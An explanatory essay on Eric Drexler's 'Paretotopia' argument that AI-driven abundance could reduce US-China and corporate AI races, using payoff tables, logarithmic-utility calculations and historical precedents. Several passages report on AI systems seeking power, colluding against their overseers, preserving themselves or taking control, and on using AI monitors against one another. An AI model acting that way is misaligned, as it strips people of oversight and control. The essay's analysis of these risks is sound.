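# Paretotopia: whether AI-enabled abundance would reduce conflict over advanced AI

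## AI services, AI races and the terms of the dispute

Paretotopia is the engineer Eric Drexler's name for a future, achievable with advanced artificial intelligence (AI), in which almost everyone is far better off than today and almost no one is worse off. The word combines "utopia" with the name of the economist Vilfredo Pareto. In the talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler (2018) argued that if AI multiplies the world's resources enough, rivals will gain more from a safe and reasonably fair division than from fighting over who gets most. Much of the dispute about that claim is over why parties would race or fight for AI if it could make all of them much richer.

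Some of the people building AI expect both abundance and a commercial race. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company, predicted in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI could "create a world of abundance and empowerment", but also warned that a commercial "race to the bottom" makes its dangers worse.

### AI races and the rivals in them

An AI race is a contest to build more capable AI sooner than others, in which the rivals give up safety for speed. Safety takes time because developers have to test a model, study whether it pursues the goals they meant to give it, and hold it back if it does not. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that racing shortens the time for this work, draws money and researchers away from it, and makes rivals less willing to share what they learn. They see three dangers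 in a race between states: the other side may win, the contest may set off a war, and humans may lose control of the AI, in which case neither side wins.

The states in question are the United States and China. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. President Trump has said, "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" It is less clear that China is racing. Rendall and colleagues find neither the secrecy nor the technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and nothing in China's public conduct that looks like a dash for superintelligence. They point out that the United States has not consistently acted as if it were in a race either, since it has let Nvidia ship some of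 its advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions. They worry that American talk of a race could start one.

Companies race too, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Over one weekend in September 2026, leaders of all four called for slower development or agreed with the call. Connor Martin, a national security fellow interviewed for the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, doubted that they would act on it, because no company wants to slow down alone. Companies also have a financial reason to race. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that firms will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over five years, and the leading developers must outpace competitors to profit from that spending. Competition need not work against safety, however. Amodei says that Anthropic has tried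 to get companies to compete on safety, and Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, finds that China's AI industry can no longer easily treat safety as a minor concern.

### AI services and abundance

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, described advanced AI as a growing stock of services that perform bounded tasks on request, with limited time and resources, rather than as the single artificial mind with its own aims found in many accounts. His standard example is a translation system, which might draw on more chemistry, history and psychology than any human translator knows but would still only translate. Some services do plan and pursue goals, as a self-driving car must, but Drexler treats such agents as products built for particular jobs. When someone needs a task done that no existing system can do, other services develop a new system for it, so together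 the services could come to cover nearly all useful work.

In this view, people are the main source of conflict. A translation system has no rivals, but armed forces can use AI services as easily as hospitals can, and those services include battle tactics and strategic planning. In a 2018 talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler said he worried more about whether organisations were aligned with general goals than about whether they would build aligned AI. Rendall and colleagues are less sure that AI will remain a tool. They think a superintelligent system might seek power of its own accord, whatever goal its makers intended.

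The path from AI services to wealth starts with AI research. If AI can take over human tasks one by one, it can take over the tasks of AI research, and better AI then speeds up the development of still better AI. The same reasoning applies to the rest of the economy. In the later essay *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler calls the result "implementation capacity", the ability to design, develop, produce, deploy and adapt complex systems at scale. Some of that capacity can be used to build more of it, as when automated factories make the equipment for more automated factories.

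Abundance here means growth in productive capacity by a large factor within a period that decision-makers plan for. Drexler's usual example is a thousandfold increase. The time limit matters as much as the factor. Drexler's 2024 essay *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* gives 3.5 per cent a year as the typical rate of world growth. At that rate, a thousandfold increase takes about two hundred years, and no government makes policy that far ahead. Drexler's argument depends on leaders facing the whole expansion as something close to a single choice.

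Growth on that scale may come slowly or not at all. Rendall and colleagues note the sceptics' point that even a brilliant idea must pass through procurement and production before it changes an economy. But most of the argument over Paretotopia is about whether abundance, if it came, would make rivals any less dangerous to one another.

### Shares, gains and baselines

A contest is zero-sum when one side's gain equals the other's loss. Suppose two states, A and B, divide a fixed 100 units of resources equally. If A raises its share from 50 to 60, B's share falls to 40.

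A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. If A and B each start with 50 and the total grows from 100 to 150, a division of 90 to A and 60 to B is a Pareto improvement. A division of 110 to A and 40 to B is not, because B ends up with less than before.

The contest over shares remains zero-sum after growth, because once the total is 150, every further unit for A still comes out of B's share. Whether a change counts as a Pareto improvement also depends on the baseline it is measured from. Drexler measures from the present, and by that baseline a state that ends up with 90 has done well. But a government confident of winning a race may measure from what it expects to hold after victory. If its generals think they could seize 110, ending up with 90 means giving up 20.

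Diminishing marginal utility means that each additional unit of a good is worth less to its owner than the one before. A household may gain far more from its first car than from its fifth.

Drexler makes this idea precise with logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of resources adds the same value. Going from $100,000 to $200,000 then adds as much value as going from $100 million to $200 million. If Q is the quantity of resources, the value can be written as log₂ Q, which rises by 1 with each doubling. A thousandfold increase adds just under 10, since ten doublings multiply a quantity by 1,024. The formula covers only how much people value what their own resources buy them, and doesn't include what their neighbours own.

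That omission is why the debate separates absolute from relative gains. An absolute gain is what a party gains compared with its own starting point, and a relative gain is what it gains compared with its rival. Suppose A and B both start at 50, and A rises to 500 while B rises to 1,000. A is now ten times richer than it was, but has half as much as B. This is a very good outcome for A if it wants to spend the money on hospitals and holidays, but if it expects to face B's army one day, it may prefer that both had stayed at 50.

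### Two games

Game theorists study such choices with payoff tables. In the two tables here, A and B each choose whether to race or to hold back to a pace that safety work can match. A's choice determines the row and B's the column. Each cell gives A's payoff, then B's, and higher numbers are better. The numbers are only illustrative.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting (here, racing) whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Two firms are in this position if both would profit from high prices but each gains by undercutting the other.

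| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the table, if B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is better by one point either way, so A races. B reasons the same way, so both race and get 2 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. A promise to hold back does not help unless something enforces it, because A would race even if it were certain that B would not.

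In an assurance game, also called a stag hunt or trust dilemma, cooperating is each side's best choice if it expects the other to cooperate. The name "stag hunt" comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together. Each can catch a hare alone, and will go after one if he suspects the other will leave his post.

| Assurance game | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
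| **A races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

If its rival holds back, A now gets 4 by holding back too and only 3 by racing, but A still does better to race if its rival races. So the game has two stable outcomes, in which both sides hold back or both race, and which one occurs depends on what each side expects the other to do.

Whether A does better by holding back depends on how likely it thinks B is to do the same. If A puts that probability at p, its expected payoff is 4p + 1(1 − p) from holding back and 3p + 2(1 − p) from racing, so holding back is better when p is above one half. If the payoff for being the only one to hold back falls from 1 to −4, the threshold rises to six sevenths, or about 86 per cent. Both sides still prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome, but if each sees a one-in-five chance that the other will race, racing has the higher expected payoff.

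People often call a situation a prisoner's dilemma when it may be an assurance game. Martin says the AI companies see themselves in "a kind of prisoner's dilemma", because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wants to slow down without some assurance that the other will not take advantage. If assurance would be enough, the companies are in an assurance game and lack a way to check on each other. If either would press ahead even if the other were certain to hold back, they need penalties or a change in what winning is worth. Whether abundance can change what winning is worth is one of the main points in dispute.

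### Security, and goods that do not multiply

In a security dilemma, steps one state takes to protect itself make others less safe, so they arm in response. If one nuclear power builds a missile shield, its rival may conclude that the shield is meant to let that power strike first and survive retaliation. The rival then builds more missiles, and both states have spent money without becoming safer. Drexler hopes states can escape this through defensive stability, in which defences are strong enough, and visibly only defensive, so that a rival's wealth does not threaten a state's safety. He does not expect wealth alone to produce this stability: "Radical abundance addresses motivation; it doesn't address security."

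AI makes the problem worse if it can yield a decisive advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals. A state that sees a rival approaching such a lead might consider preventive war, an attack made now because the attacker expects to be weaker later. The alternative is a deal in which the leader promises the laggard a generous share of the proceeds. Such a deal can fail because of a commitment problem, in which one side cannot bind itself to keep a bargain that would leave both better off. Once the leader is strong enough to ignore the laggard, the laggard has no way to enforce the promise.

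Some of the things people fight over do not become more plentiful as output grows. A positional good is one whose value depends on having more of it, or a higher rank, than others. Every country could build more ships, but only one can have the largest navy. Sacred values are things people refuse to trade for material benefits, such as national honour or holy land in Jerusalem, and higher incomes do not create more of them.

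### The four positions

Drexler argues that large enough abundance, combined with credible defence, would give rivals more to gain from a safe, fair share than from fighting for most of the total. Scholars who think states compete for relative power reply that a state will resist a deal that makes it richer if a rival would gain more. Others point to fear: states that would gladly grow rich together may still race or attack because neither can trust how the other will use its power. A fourth view is that people fight for rank, honour, sacred places and power over one another, which no increase in production can supply to everyone.

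## Drexler's case that abundance aligns interests

Drexler has made the argument in three main texts, and his claims about what abundance would achieve became more modest over time. In the 2018 talk, given in London to effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good), he said that the prospect of great abundance would make fighting over resources in the South China Sea look absurd. He was more careful in the 2024 essay of the same title, and added notes on where his model misleads. The essay is part of his online series *AI Prospects*, where he argued in May 2025 that no one should bet the future on winning an AI arms race. In his summary of the series, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he writes that the prospect of abundance "can't eliminate competition, but can blunt incentives for existential gambles".

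All three texts use nearly the same model. Two parties, which could be people, companies or states, have a stock of resources to divide.

### From a fixed total to a thousandfold increase

Drexler imagines that A and B each hold half of one unit. While the total is fixed, anything A gains comes from B. He then asks what happens if the total grows by 50 per cent, or a thousandfold.

Drexler makes the comparison with curves, but his assumptions also give exact figures. The table uses logarithmic utility, measuring value as the natural logarithm of the ratio of what a party ends up with to the half unit it has today. Zero means no change, and a doubling is worth 0.69. Using log₂ would make a doubling worth 1 but wouldn't affect the comparisons.

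| Total resources | Value of an equal share | Value of a 90 per cent share | Value of a 10 per cent share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no growth) | 0 | 0.59 | −1.61 |
| 1.5 (50 per cent growth) | 0.41 | 0.99 | −1.20 |
| 1,000 (thousandfold growth) | 6.91 | 7.50 | 5.30 |

With no growth, A gains 0.59 by raising its share to 90 per cent, and B loses 1.61. B loses more than A gains because the same resources matter more to a party that is running short. Their interests still conflict, because A is better off taking the resources.

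Growth of 50 per cent allows both to gain, and an equal split is worth 0.41 to each. But A could more than double its gain by taking 90 per cent of the new total, which would leave B much worse off than if the economy had never grown. B needs a third of the new total to keep what it had before. As Drexler points out, 50 per cent is a lot of growth by the standards of ordinary planning, yet it still leaves each side with good reason to try to take most of the total and to fear that the other will.

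After thousandfold growth, an equal split is worth 6.91 to each party and a 90 per cent share is worth 7.50. The party with the remaining tenth gains 5.30, because it is now two hundred times richer than before. It would need only one two-thousandth of the total to be as wealthy as it was before the growth. Almost any division therefore leaves both parties better off. Drexler calls the region of outcomes in which everyone's gains are very large "Paretotopia".

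A comparison in the talk shows how little A gives up by being generous when growth is large. Suppose A takes all of the growth and leaves B with its original half unit. If growth is 50 per cent, this leaves B better off than if A took 90 per cent of the total. If growth is a thousandfold, it leaves B far worse off, because a tenth of the total would be a hundred units. Taking all of the thousandfold growth is worth 7.60 to A, while taking 90 per cent of the total is worth 7.50, so by giving up 0.10, A could let B gain 5.30.

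Whether a thousandfold increase is possible depends partly on energy. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) calculate that people could use a hundred times as much energy as today by capturing the sunlight that falls on less than 2 per cent of the world's oceans or deserts. Solar farms in space could supply far more. MacAskill and Moorhouse also think that once robots can do the work of factory workers, industrial output could double every few years or even every few months. If it doubled every year, a thousandfold increase would take ten years, which is within the careers of many officials.

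### The risk in taking more

With a pure logarithm, abundance doesn't reduce the extra value of a larger share. A 90 per cent share is worth 0.59 more than an equal share in every row of the table. But abundance does make that extra value smaller relative to what an equal share brings. The 0.59 is more than an equal share brings when growth is 50 per cent, but less than a tenth of what it brings when growth is a thousandfold.

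Much of the argument depends on Drexler's claim that trying to take more endangers what a party would otherwise get, or, as he put it in the talk, that "greed brings risk". A party that tries to take nearly everything provokes opposition it would not otherwise meet, and it may lose. Drexler argues that this risk gives the attempt a negative expected value, so each party does best to aim for a division that looks reasonably fair to the others. He gives global destruction as an example of what a conflict might cause.

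The chance of success that A needs to justify a grab follows from the values in the table. Suppose that a failed grab wrecks the expansion and leaves A with what it has today, a value of zero. With 50 per cent growth in prospect, A should try for the 90 per cent share if its chance of success is above 41 per cent (0.41 divided by 0.99). With a thousandfold increase in prospect, its chance must be above 92 per cent (6.91 divided by 7.50).

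In the *Framework*, Drexler argues that nobody can be justifiably confident of winning an AI race, because nobody knows how fast algorithms will improve, what rivals have developed in secret, how reliable intelligence reports are, or how a conflict would turn out if both sides used AI. He expects these uncertainties to last until it is too late to change course.

The result changes if A loses only part of its share when a grab fails. Suppose the loser keeps a tenth of the total and the contest destroys nothing. A then needs a 73 per cent chance of success whether growth is 50 per cent or thousandfold, because abundance raises the value of winning, losing and sharing by the same amount. So the argument has force only where fighting or racing endangers the growth itself, for instance through war or through humans losing control of AI. It is much weaker for a government that expects to win quickly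 with both sides' factories still standing.

### One large step, seen from today

Drexler's argument works only if leaders face the whole expansion as a single choice. A thousandfold increase is about the same as seventeen successive increases of 50 per cent. If leaders take these one at a time, measuring each from where the last one left them, they face the choice in the second row of the table seventeen times. Each time, a 90 per cent share is worth more than twice as much as an equal one. Leaders would also have to anticipate the expansion, and Drexler has a separate plan for bringing the idea into policy debate.

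Drexler also doubts the logarithm. He suggests that someone living on $100,000 a year would care far more about rising to $200,000 than about whether a sudden fortune came to $100 million or $200 million a year, though the formula treats the two differences as equal. If he is right, the logarithm overstates how much the larger share is worth as seen from today, and his case is stronger than it appears in the table.

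Evidence on how people treat risk gives this some support. Economists' index of relative risk aversion is 1 for logarithmic utility and higher for people who value extra wealth less steeply as they grow richer. MacAskill and Moorhouse write that most people's index is above 1, and that US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assume 1.4. With an index of 1.4, the value of holding x times today's resources is (1 − x^−0.4)/0.4. The extra value of a 90 per cent share over an equal one then falls from 0.45 after 50 per cent growth to 0.03 after thousandfold growth. If failure would wreck the expansion, the chance of success that A needs in the thousandfold case rises from 92 per cent under logarithmic utility to about 99 per cent. If failure would cost only part of A's share, the required chance rises from 73 to about 81 per cent, but it still doesn't depend on the size of the total.

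This argument concerns what people want for their own use. They can run out of things to buy, which is less obviously true of a defence ministry. If value rose in proportion to resources, abundance would make greed more tempting. A 90 per cent share would bring A an extra 0.6 units after 50 per cent growth, but an extra 400 after thousandfold growth.

Drexler also limits the model's scope. He thinks competition for land and its resources drove the earliest wars, between tribes, and still underlies many quarrels over religion, ethnicity and past grievances. But even if competition for resources vanished completely, he writes, its effects "would persist indefinitely".

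Drexler says in another note that great technological change will disrupt people's lives in any scenario, and he does not claim that the gains make up for it. He thinks it makes no practical difference whether a realistic future is better overall than the present, presumably because nobody can choose to stay in the present. This position is weaker than the definition of Paretotopia suggests. The model would count a country as better off if it were two hundred times richer, even if its people regretted what they had lost.

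### Satiable wants, shared goods and power

Drexler gives two further reasons to expect that abundance would soften rivalry. First, people can have enough of some goods, and the value of having more of them falls faster than logarithmic utility would imply. Second, some goods are non-rivalrous, meaning one person's use leaves no less for anyone else. If A and B both want a cure for a disease, B can use the formula without taking it from A. Drexler expects such information to make up a growing part of what people value, and nobody needs to fight over how to divide it.

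Rank is harder to deal with, but Drexler thinks abundance helps a little even there, because large differences in wealth can persist while everyone lives well. In the talk, he imagined billionaires staying on top and building starships, while the world's poorest people, still at the bottom, would have only orbital spacecraft. He said he was serious. The rich should be more willing to accept a plan that lets them keep their lead than one that takes it away, and Drexler wants policies that billionaires, the rural poor, the US military and the Chinese Communist Party could all accept.

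Drexler is much less hopeful about people who want power over others. In the 2024 essay he calls this desire "problematic" and links it to security between unequal parties. MacAskill and Moorhouse illustrate the difficulty with a country that claims resources in space before any other. Because Earth intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output, that country could come to dominate the rest, possibly without attacking anyone or making any other country poorer. Measured in resources, this would be a Pareto improvement, but the other countries would have good reason to fear it.

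Drexler accepts that abundance alone does not solve the problem of security, but he holds that one party's wealth need not threaten others. A neighbour's vast resources do no harm unless the neighbour uses them against you, and Drexler believes that defensive stability is possible even between parties of very unequal wealth. In the 2024 essay he stated this as a conclusion and left the reasons for elsewhere, though he called the subject central to whether Paretotopia could come about.

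### The assumption that AI can be steered

The two-party model assumes that A and B are the only claimants. If AI systems pursued aims of their own, A and B could agree on a fair division and then lose everything to those systems. The argument therefore depends on people being able to direct AI, and Drexler's account of AI as a set of services is meant to show how they could.

Drexler compares his proposal with the way institutions already handle large projects. One team draws up plans, others criticise them, managers choose, and separate units carry out limited tasks on fixed budgets while inspectors look for problems. Spacecraft reach the Moon this way, even though no single person understands or controls the whole mission. Drexler would put AI systems into most of these roles and leave the important choices to people, advised by other AI systems. He argues that a system whose job is to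 finish a bounded task on time has no need to gather power, and that people can reject a plan before anything acts on it.

The AI systems might work together against the people in charge. Drexler argues that designers can set them against each other as competitors, critics and monitors, so that safety doesn't depend on any one of them being trustworthy. He also thinks people expect AI to want to survive because every intelligent creature they know evolved, and evolution favors creatures that protect themselves. Developers, by contrast, select AI models for how well they do tasks. He grants that a system with persistent, unlimited goals would probably seek resources and try to preserve itself, but he thinks developers can build very capable systems without giving them such goals.

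This is a case that steerable AI is possible, but the abundance argument also depends on rivals building it when they are in a hurry. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there are reasonable arguments that, without a concerted effort to prevent it, AI systems will end up with the wrong goals and take control. Owen Cotton-Barratt, a sympathetic reader, notes in *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* that Drexler says little about situations where people would want AI agents that act for themselves.

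Steerable AI would also follow its owners' orders, including orders to act against other people. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that a dictator with loyal robot soldiers and officials would no longer need the human supporters who can now desert him. Drexler's argument therefore depends more on who controls AI as AI becomes more steerable.

### How others have taken up the idea

MacAskill and Moorhouse make a similar argument about an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI takes over research and produces perhaps a century of technological progress in a decade. They think the prospect of shared wealth on that scale "could strongly encourage cooperation" if leaders knew what was coming, because managing the change well would matter more than getting a slightly larger share.

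In a footnote, MacAskill and Moorhouse give a reason to cooperate that does not depend on logarithmic utility. By default, they expect the United States and China to compete and perhaps to sabotage each other. But if the world needs cooperation to reach abundance safely, a smaller share of the result may be more than either country could expect from winning. Suppose cooperation produces 1,000 units and a contest produces only 100. Then 30 per cent of the first total is 300 units and 90 per cent of the second is 90, so a government that values every unit equally would still prefer to cooperate. Like Drexler's version, this argument works only if the contest shrinks the total. MacAskill and Moorhouse limit their claim to cases where cooperation leads to abundance, and they warn that a few people might keep most of the gains or that established interests might block the growth.

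They also expect AI to make agreements easier to reach and keep. For example, two countries could build limits into their automated armies that each could verify. Drexler's two-party model doesn't cover how A and B would negotiate or enforce a division, so AI that helped with this would fill a gap in the model.

The term "Paretotopia" has spread beyond AI. In *Crypto Tools for Paretotopia*, a talk for the Foresight Institute, Benet proposed using cryptocurrency technology to increase resources and to direct money towards projects that serve the common good. He borrows the idea that a larger total makes cooperation easier, but his talk does little to test Drexler's claim about a thousandfold increase.

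Cotton-Barratt describes Drexler's approach as "strategic judo". Drexler wants to change governments' situation, and their understanding of it, so that pursuing their own interests leads to good outcomes, rather than press them to behave well. Cotton-Barratt finds this valuable but incomplete, and would like someone to work out which concrete actions would move the world towards Paretotopia or away from it.

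The fullest list of what the idea takes for granted is in *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey of hopeful accounts of the world after artificial general intelligence. It groups Paretotopia with proposals for AI agents that bargain on people's behalf and for coalitions that can defend themselves against attackers. In this group of ideas, abundance makes cooperation attractive, better bargaining makes it practical, and strong defence makes it last. The survey finds four main assumptions:

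- Power stays spread out enough that no one can impose an outcome on everyone else.
- The parties value each extra unit of resources less than the one before, and care more about absolute gains than about their position relative to others.
- Defence can be made strong enough that attacking those who cooperate does not pay.
- Leaders find the forecasts of abundance believable enough to act on them now.

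Drexler states versions of the last three himself. The first is hard to see in his model because A and B start with equal holdings and an equal ability to resist. If A were strong enough to take 90 per cent at no risk, it would gain 0.59, however large the total had become.

The survey also raises the question of what would prevent a "last scramble" for position before abundance arrives. AI would be improving quickly in those years, while the means of making and checking agreements would still be incomplete. Drexler's curves compare today with a world a thousand times richer. They leave out the time in between, when a government might believe that a short burst of effort would permanently determine its share.

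## Earlier arguments that plenty would end conflict

Philosophers and economists have argued since at least the eighteenth century that people would stop fighting over goods if there were enough of them. Most meant conflict within a society, between rich and poor or between classes. Drexler applies a similar idea to rival states, and he faces several objections that are as old as the idea.

### Plenty and the rules of property

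The Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of Justice* (1751), imagined a world where nature gave everyone all they could want without work. He thought nobody there would have invented justice, by which he meant mainly the rules of property, because anyone whose possession was taken could pick up another just as good. He pointed out that people already treat air as unowned, and land too in fertile countries with few inhabitants.

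Hume wanted to show that property rules exist only because they are useful, not to predict plenty. He saw how easily a shortage could return. Defenders of the freedom of the seas argued that ships do not use up the ocean. Hume agreed, but noted that the advantages of navigation do run out, which is why some states still claimed parts of the sea.

Hume also thought that justice depends on some equality of strength. If people lived among rational creatures too weak ever to resist them, he wrote, people should treat these creatures gently, but the creatures would keep their possessions only by permission. He believed that Europeans had been tempted to see Native Americans this way and had thrown off "all restraints of justice" towards them. A state that fell far behind in AI could end up in the same position.

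Hume had a version of diminishing marginal utility. He wrote that when we depart from equality, "we rob the poor of more satisfaction than we add to the rich". He still rejected equal division because he thought differences in skill and effort would soon upset it, and any authority strong enough to restore it would become a tyranny.

His thought experiment covers only material goods, but people also fight over love, honour and faith. The poets he cites seem to have noticed this, since their golden age had people without avarice, ambition or cruelty as well as rivers of wine and milk.

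### Whether people would use up the surplus

William Godwin, an English radical, thought plenty would change people's characters. In *Of Property*, the last part of his *Political Justice* (1793), he linked the end of coercion and punishment to a fair distribution of property. He blamed the existing system of property for oppression, servility and fraud, and thought envy, malice and revenge went with them. If people lived amid plenty and shared it equally, he expected all of these to die out, since nobody would have a "little store" to guard. Godwin's argument required plenty to be shared equally, whereas Drexler's does not.

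Thomas Malthus quoted Godwin's prediction in *An Essay on the Principle of Population* (1798) to refute it. He argued that population can double every 25 years if nothing checks it, while farmers can add at most a roughly fixed amount to each year's harvest. Plenty would therefore lead people to have more children, who would eat the surplus. Malthus estimated that population growth would destroy the society Godwin imagined within about thirty years.

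Godwin replied in *Of Population* (1820), disputing that the human population grows so readily. One of his examples came from Aristotle, who wrote that Sparta's territory could support more than thirty thousand soldiers, though its citizens had fallen to a thousand.

In today's rich countries, birth rates fell as food became more plentiful, the opposite of what Malthus's argument suggests. Population growth would also be too slow to spoil Drexler's scenario. Even if population doubled every 25 years, it would take about 250 years to absorb a thousandfold increase in output, though people's wants can grow much faster.

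Karl Marx made abundance a condition of communism. In *The German Ideology*, written with Friedrich Engels in the 1840s, he argued that without a great increase in production, common ownership would only spread poverty and restart the struggle over necessities. In the *Critique of the Gotha Programme* (1875), he put off distribution according to need until a later stage of communism, when wealth would be more plentiful. He expected capitalism to build most of the necessary productive capacity first. Adam Smith had credited technological progress to the division of labour and the growth of markets, but, as *Technology and Socialist Strategy* (2015) explains, Marx traced it to divisions between classes, so in his account class conflict helps to produce the abundance that will eventually end it.

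Later socialists doubted that such a stage would come. The economist Alec Nove argued in *The Economics of Feasible Socialism* (1983) that abundance would have to mean enough of everything for everyone at zero price. He saw no prospect of that, so he thought a socialist society would still have to decide who went without what. The Marxist philosopher G. A. Cohen concluded in the 1990s that, because of the planet's limits, socialists could not rely on abundance to make equality painless.

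Murray Bookchin, an American anarchist, was more hopeful. In *Post-Scarcity Anarchism* (1971), he argued that scarcity had long given rulers and property owners an excuse for their power, and that automation was removing it. He thought communities could run small, flexible machines themselves, without the transitional workers' state that Marxists wanted. He did not expect machines alone to free anyone, since the existing hierarchies controlled them and could keep people in want. In *The Ecology of Freedom* (1982), he argued that hierarchy began before economic classes did, with the authority of the old over the young. If so, abundance could remove a justification for domination without removing the desire to dominate.

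John Maynard Keynes made the best-known forecast of plenty in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He predicted that within a century living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high, and that the economic problem, the struggle for subsistence, might be solved or nearly so. People would work perhaps fifteen hours a week, mostly to keep themselves content. They would come to see the love of money for its own sake as a disorder, though some would still pursue wealth blindly.

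Keynes expected economic growth to make people richer and shorten their working hours. An article in Project Syndicate (2014) reported that developed countries were about as rich as he had expected, but that most people with jobs still worked around 40 hours a week and hours had not fallen since the early 1980s.

Keynes's own essay contains one likely reason why people still work long hours. He divided needs into absolute ones, which we feel whatever others have, and relative ones, which we feel only if meeting them lifts us above other people. He thought relative needs might be insatiable, because they rise with the general standard of living, but he based his forecast on absolute needs, which he thought could soon be met. The publisher's summary of Pecchi and Piga's *Revisiting Keynes*, a collection of responses to the essay, describes the people in his forecast as having lost "the desire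 to consume for the sake of consumption". The economist Fred Hirsch later built a theory of positional goods on relative needs. These needs are probably not the whole explanation, since people may also work long hours because they enjoy their jobs or because little of the economic growth reached them.

Keynes did not claim that plenty would bring peace. He assumed "no important wars" in his forecast, and listed the determination to avoid wars and civil strife among the things that would decide how fast plenty arrived.

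Keynes also traced Britain's foreign investments to treasure that Francis Drake stole from Spain in 1580. Queen Elizabeth invested about £40,000 of her share. Keynes calculated that this sum, growing at 3¼ per cent a year, would have reached £4 billion by 1930, about the value of all Britain's foreign investments. Growth made the theft more valuable, so the example counts against the view that the prospect of growth discourages people from seizing wealth.

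### Growth as a substitute for class struggle

Western Europe after the Second World War offers a partial test of the idea, because growth there seemed to reduce conflict over who got what. In *The politics of productivity*, the historian Charles Maier (1977) argued that American policymakers set out to turn political disputes into problems of output. Workers and employers would put off their quarrel over distribution, and both would live better as output grew. Maier judged that the approach worked for almost two decades.

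*The Two Postwar Eras and the Conditions for Stability* (Maier, 1981) describes how unions held back wage demands so firms could invest more, which raised later wages. In the 1950s capital formation reached 27 per cent of national income in West Germany and 20 per cent in France and Italy. The share of income going to wages stayed level or fell slightly, yet workers grew richer and their leaders mostly kept to the bargain.

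The economic historian Brad DeLong (1997), in *Slouching Towards Utopia*, used a calculation to show why the bargain made sense. The poorer 80 per cent of a population typically receives about half of all income. If a revolution cut the top fifth's share from 50 to 30 per cent, everyone else's average income would rise by 40 per cent. Growth at the post-war pace would bring the same gain in twenty years. So a revolution would be worthwhile only if it set growth back by less than twenty years, and DeLong thought the communist revolutions had set it back by far more.

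This is close to Drexler's point that greed is risky. DeLong writes that post-war politicians of left and right had seen the class struggles of the 1920s and 1930s end in disaster for everyone, so they were more interested in compromise than in victory.

Growth was only one cause of the calm. Maier also cites American aid, the Cold War, and the exhaustion of workers in Germany, Italy and Japan, where fascist governments had broken up their organisations. When another historian, J. H. Hexter, suggested to him that people were simply tired of despotism, Maier answered that people rarely want despotism or war but sometimes get them anyway.

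The truce also left some people out. The economist Robert Lekachman (1976) wrote that nearly everyone in the United States had received something from each year's growth, but that Black and Puerto Rican Americans had not. Maier found that colonial, religious and ethnic disputes still aroused the most political passion in Europe. Conflict over income returned in the 1970s, after 25 years in which he thought it had been "astonishingly low".

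The post-war record supports a limited version of the claim. Expected growth can persuade rivals to postpone a fight over shares, at least while the growth continues and both sides remember the damage from the last fight. But these rivals lived under governments that could enforce contracts, and workers who felt cheated could strike or vote. States have much weaker ways to enforce agreements with one another, and the Cold War went on during the same decades of growth.

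### Conquest that does not pay

The British writer Norman Angell addressed rivalry between states in *The Great Illusion* (1910), but he did not expect scarcity to end. He argued that conquest was no longer profitable because modern wealth depends on credit and contracts that cross borders. A conqueror who confiscates a rival's property therefore destroys much of its value and damages his own economy. As evidence, Angell cited small, weakly armed countries whose people were often more prosperous than those of the great empires.

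Angell had said that war was futile, but the outbreak of war in 1914 made him famous for supposedly saying it could not happen. The war does show that states may not act on arguments about what they stand to gain.

Angell's reasoning would strengthen the weakest part of Drexler's model by explaining why even a quick victory might endanger the growth from AI. But it assumes that wealth disappears when people lose confidence or refuse to cooperate. Automated factories and data centres might keep working for whoever captured them, which could make conquest profitable again.

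### What is new in Drexler's argument

Drexler had written about abundance and conflict long before his 2018 talk. *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced many readers to molecular assemblers, hypothetical machines that would build things, including copies of themselves, by putting molecules in place. He thought such machines could use sunlight and raw materials from space to create enough wealth for people to prosper without taking from one another.

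Drexler already discussed rivalry between states in that book, but mainly as a danger. He warned that the first state to have assemblers and advanced AI might overpower all the others. He wanted democracies to stay ahead in the technology and to develop "active shields", automated defences against its misuse. He now argues instead that nobody should stake the future on winning a race.

*Radical Abundance* (2013) dealt with atomically precise manufacturing, a factory-based version of the same technology. Drexler expected it to make goods cheaply from common materials, which would upset trade and military planning but also weaken some of the old reasons to compete for resources. The book thus linked abundance more closely to national security. It did not yet treat AI services as the source of abundance, and the comparison of shares on a logarithmic scale came later, in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*.

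Drexler's current argument differs from the older ones mainly in assuming a single large jump in wealth. Hume described a world that had always been rich, and Keynes expected plenty to arrive "gradually, not as a catastrophe". An eightfold rise over a century is about 2.1 per cent a year, too slow for any government to treat as one decision. Even if leaders could decide on the whole rise at once, it would discourage a grab less than a thousandfold rise would. Assuming Drexler's logarithmic utility and that a failed grab would wreck the growth, a state would need a 78 per cent chance of success to justify trying for nine-tenths of the total, compared with 92 per cent in the thousandfold case.

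The Paretotopia argument is new mainly in combining rivalry between states with growth. Angell's argument involved rival states but not growth, and Maier's involved growth but concerned workers and employers under the same government. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* discussed both, but it relied mainly on technological leadership and defence to keep the peace, and much less on the size of the potential gains.

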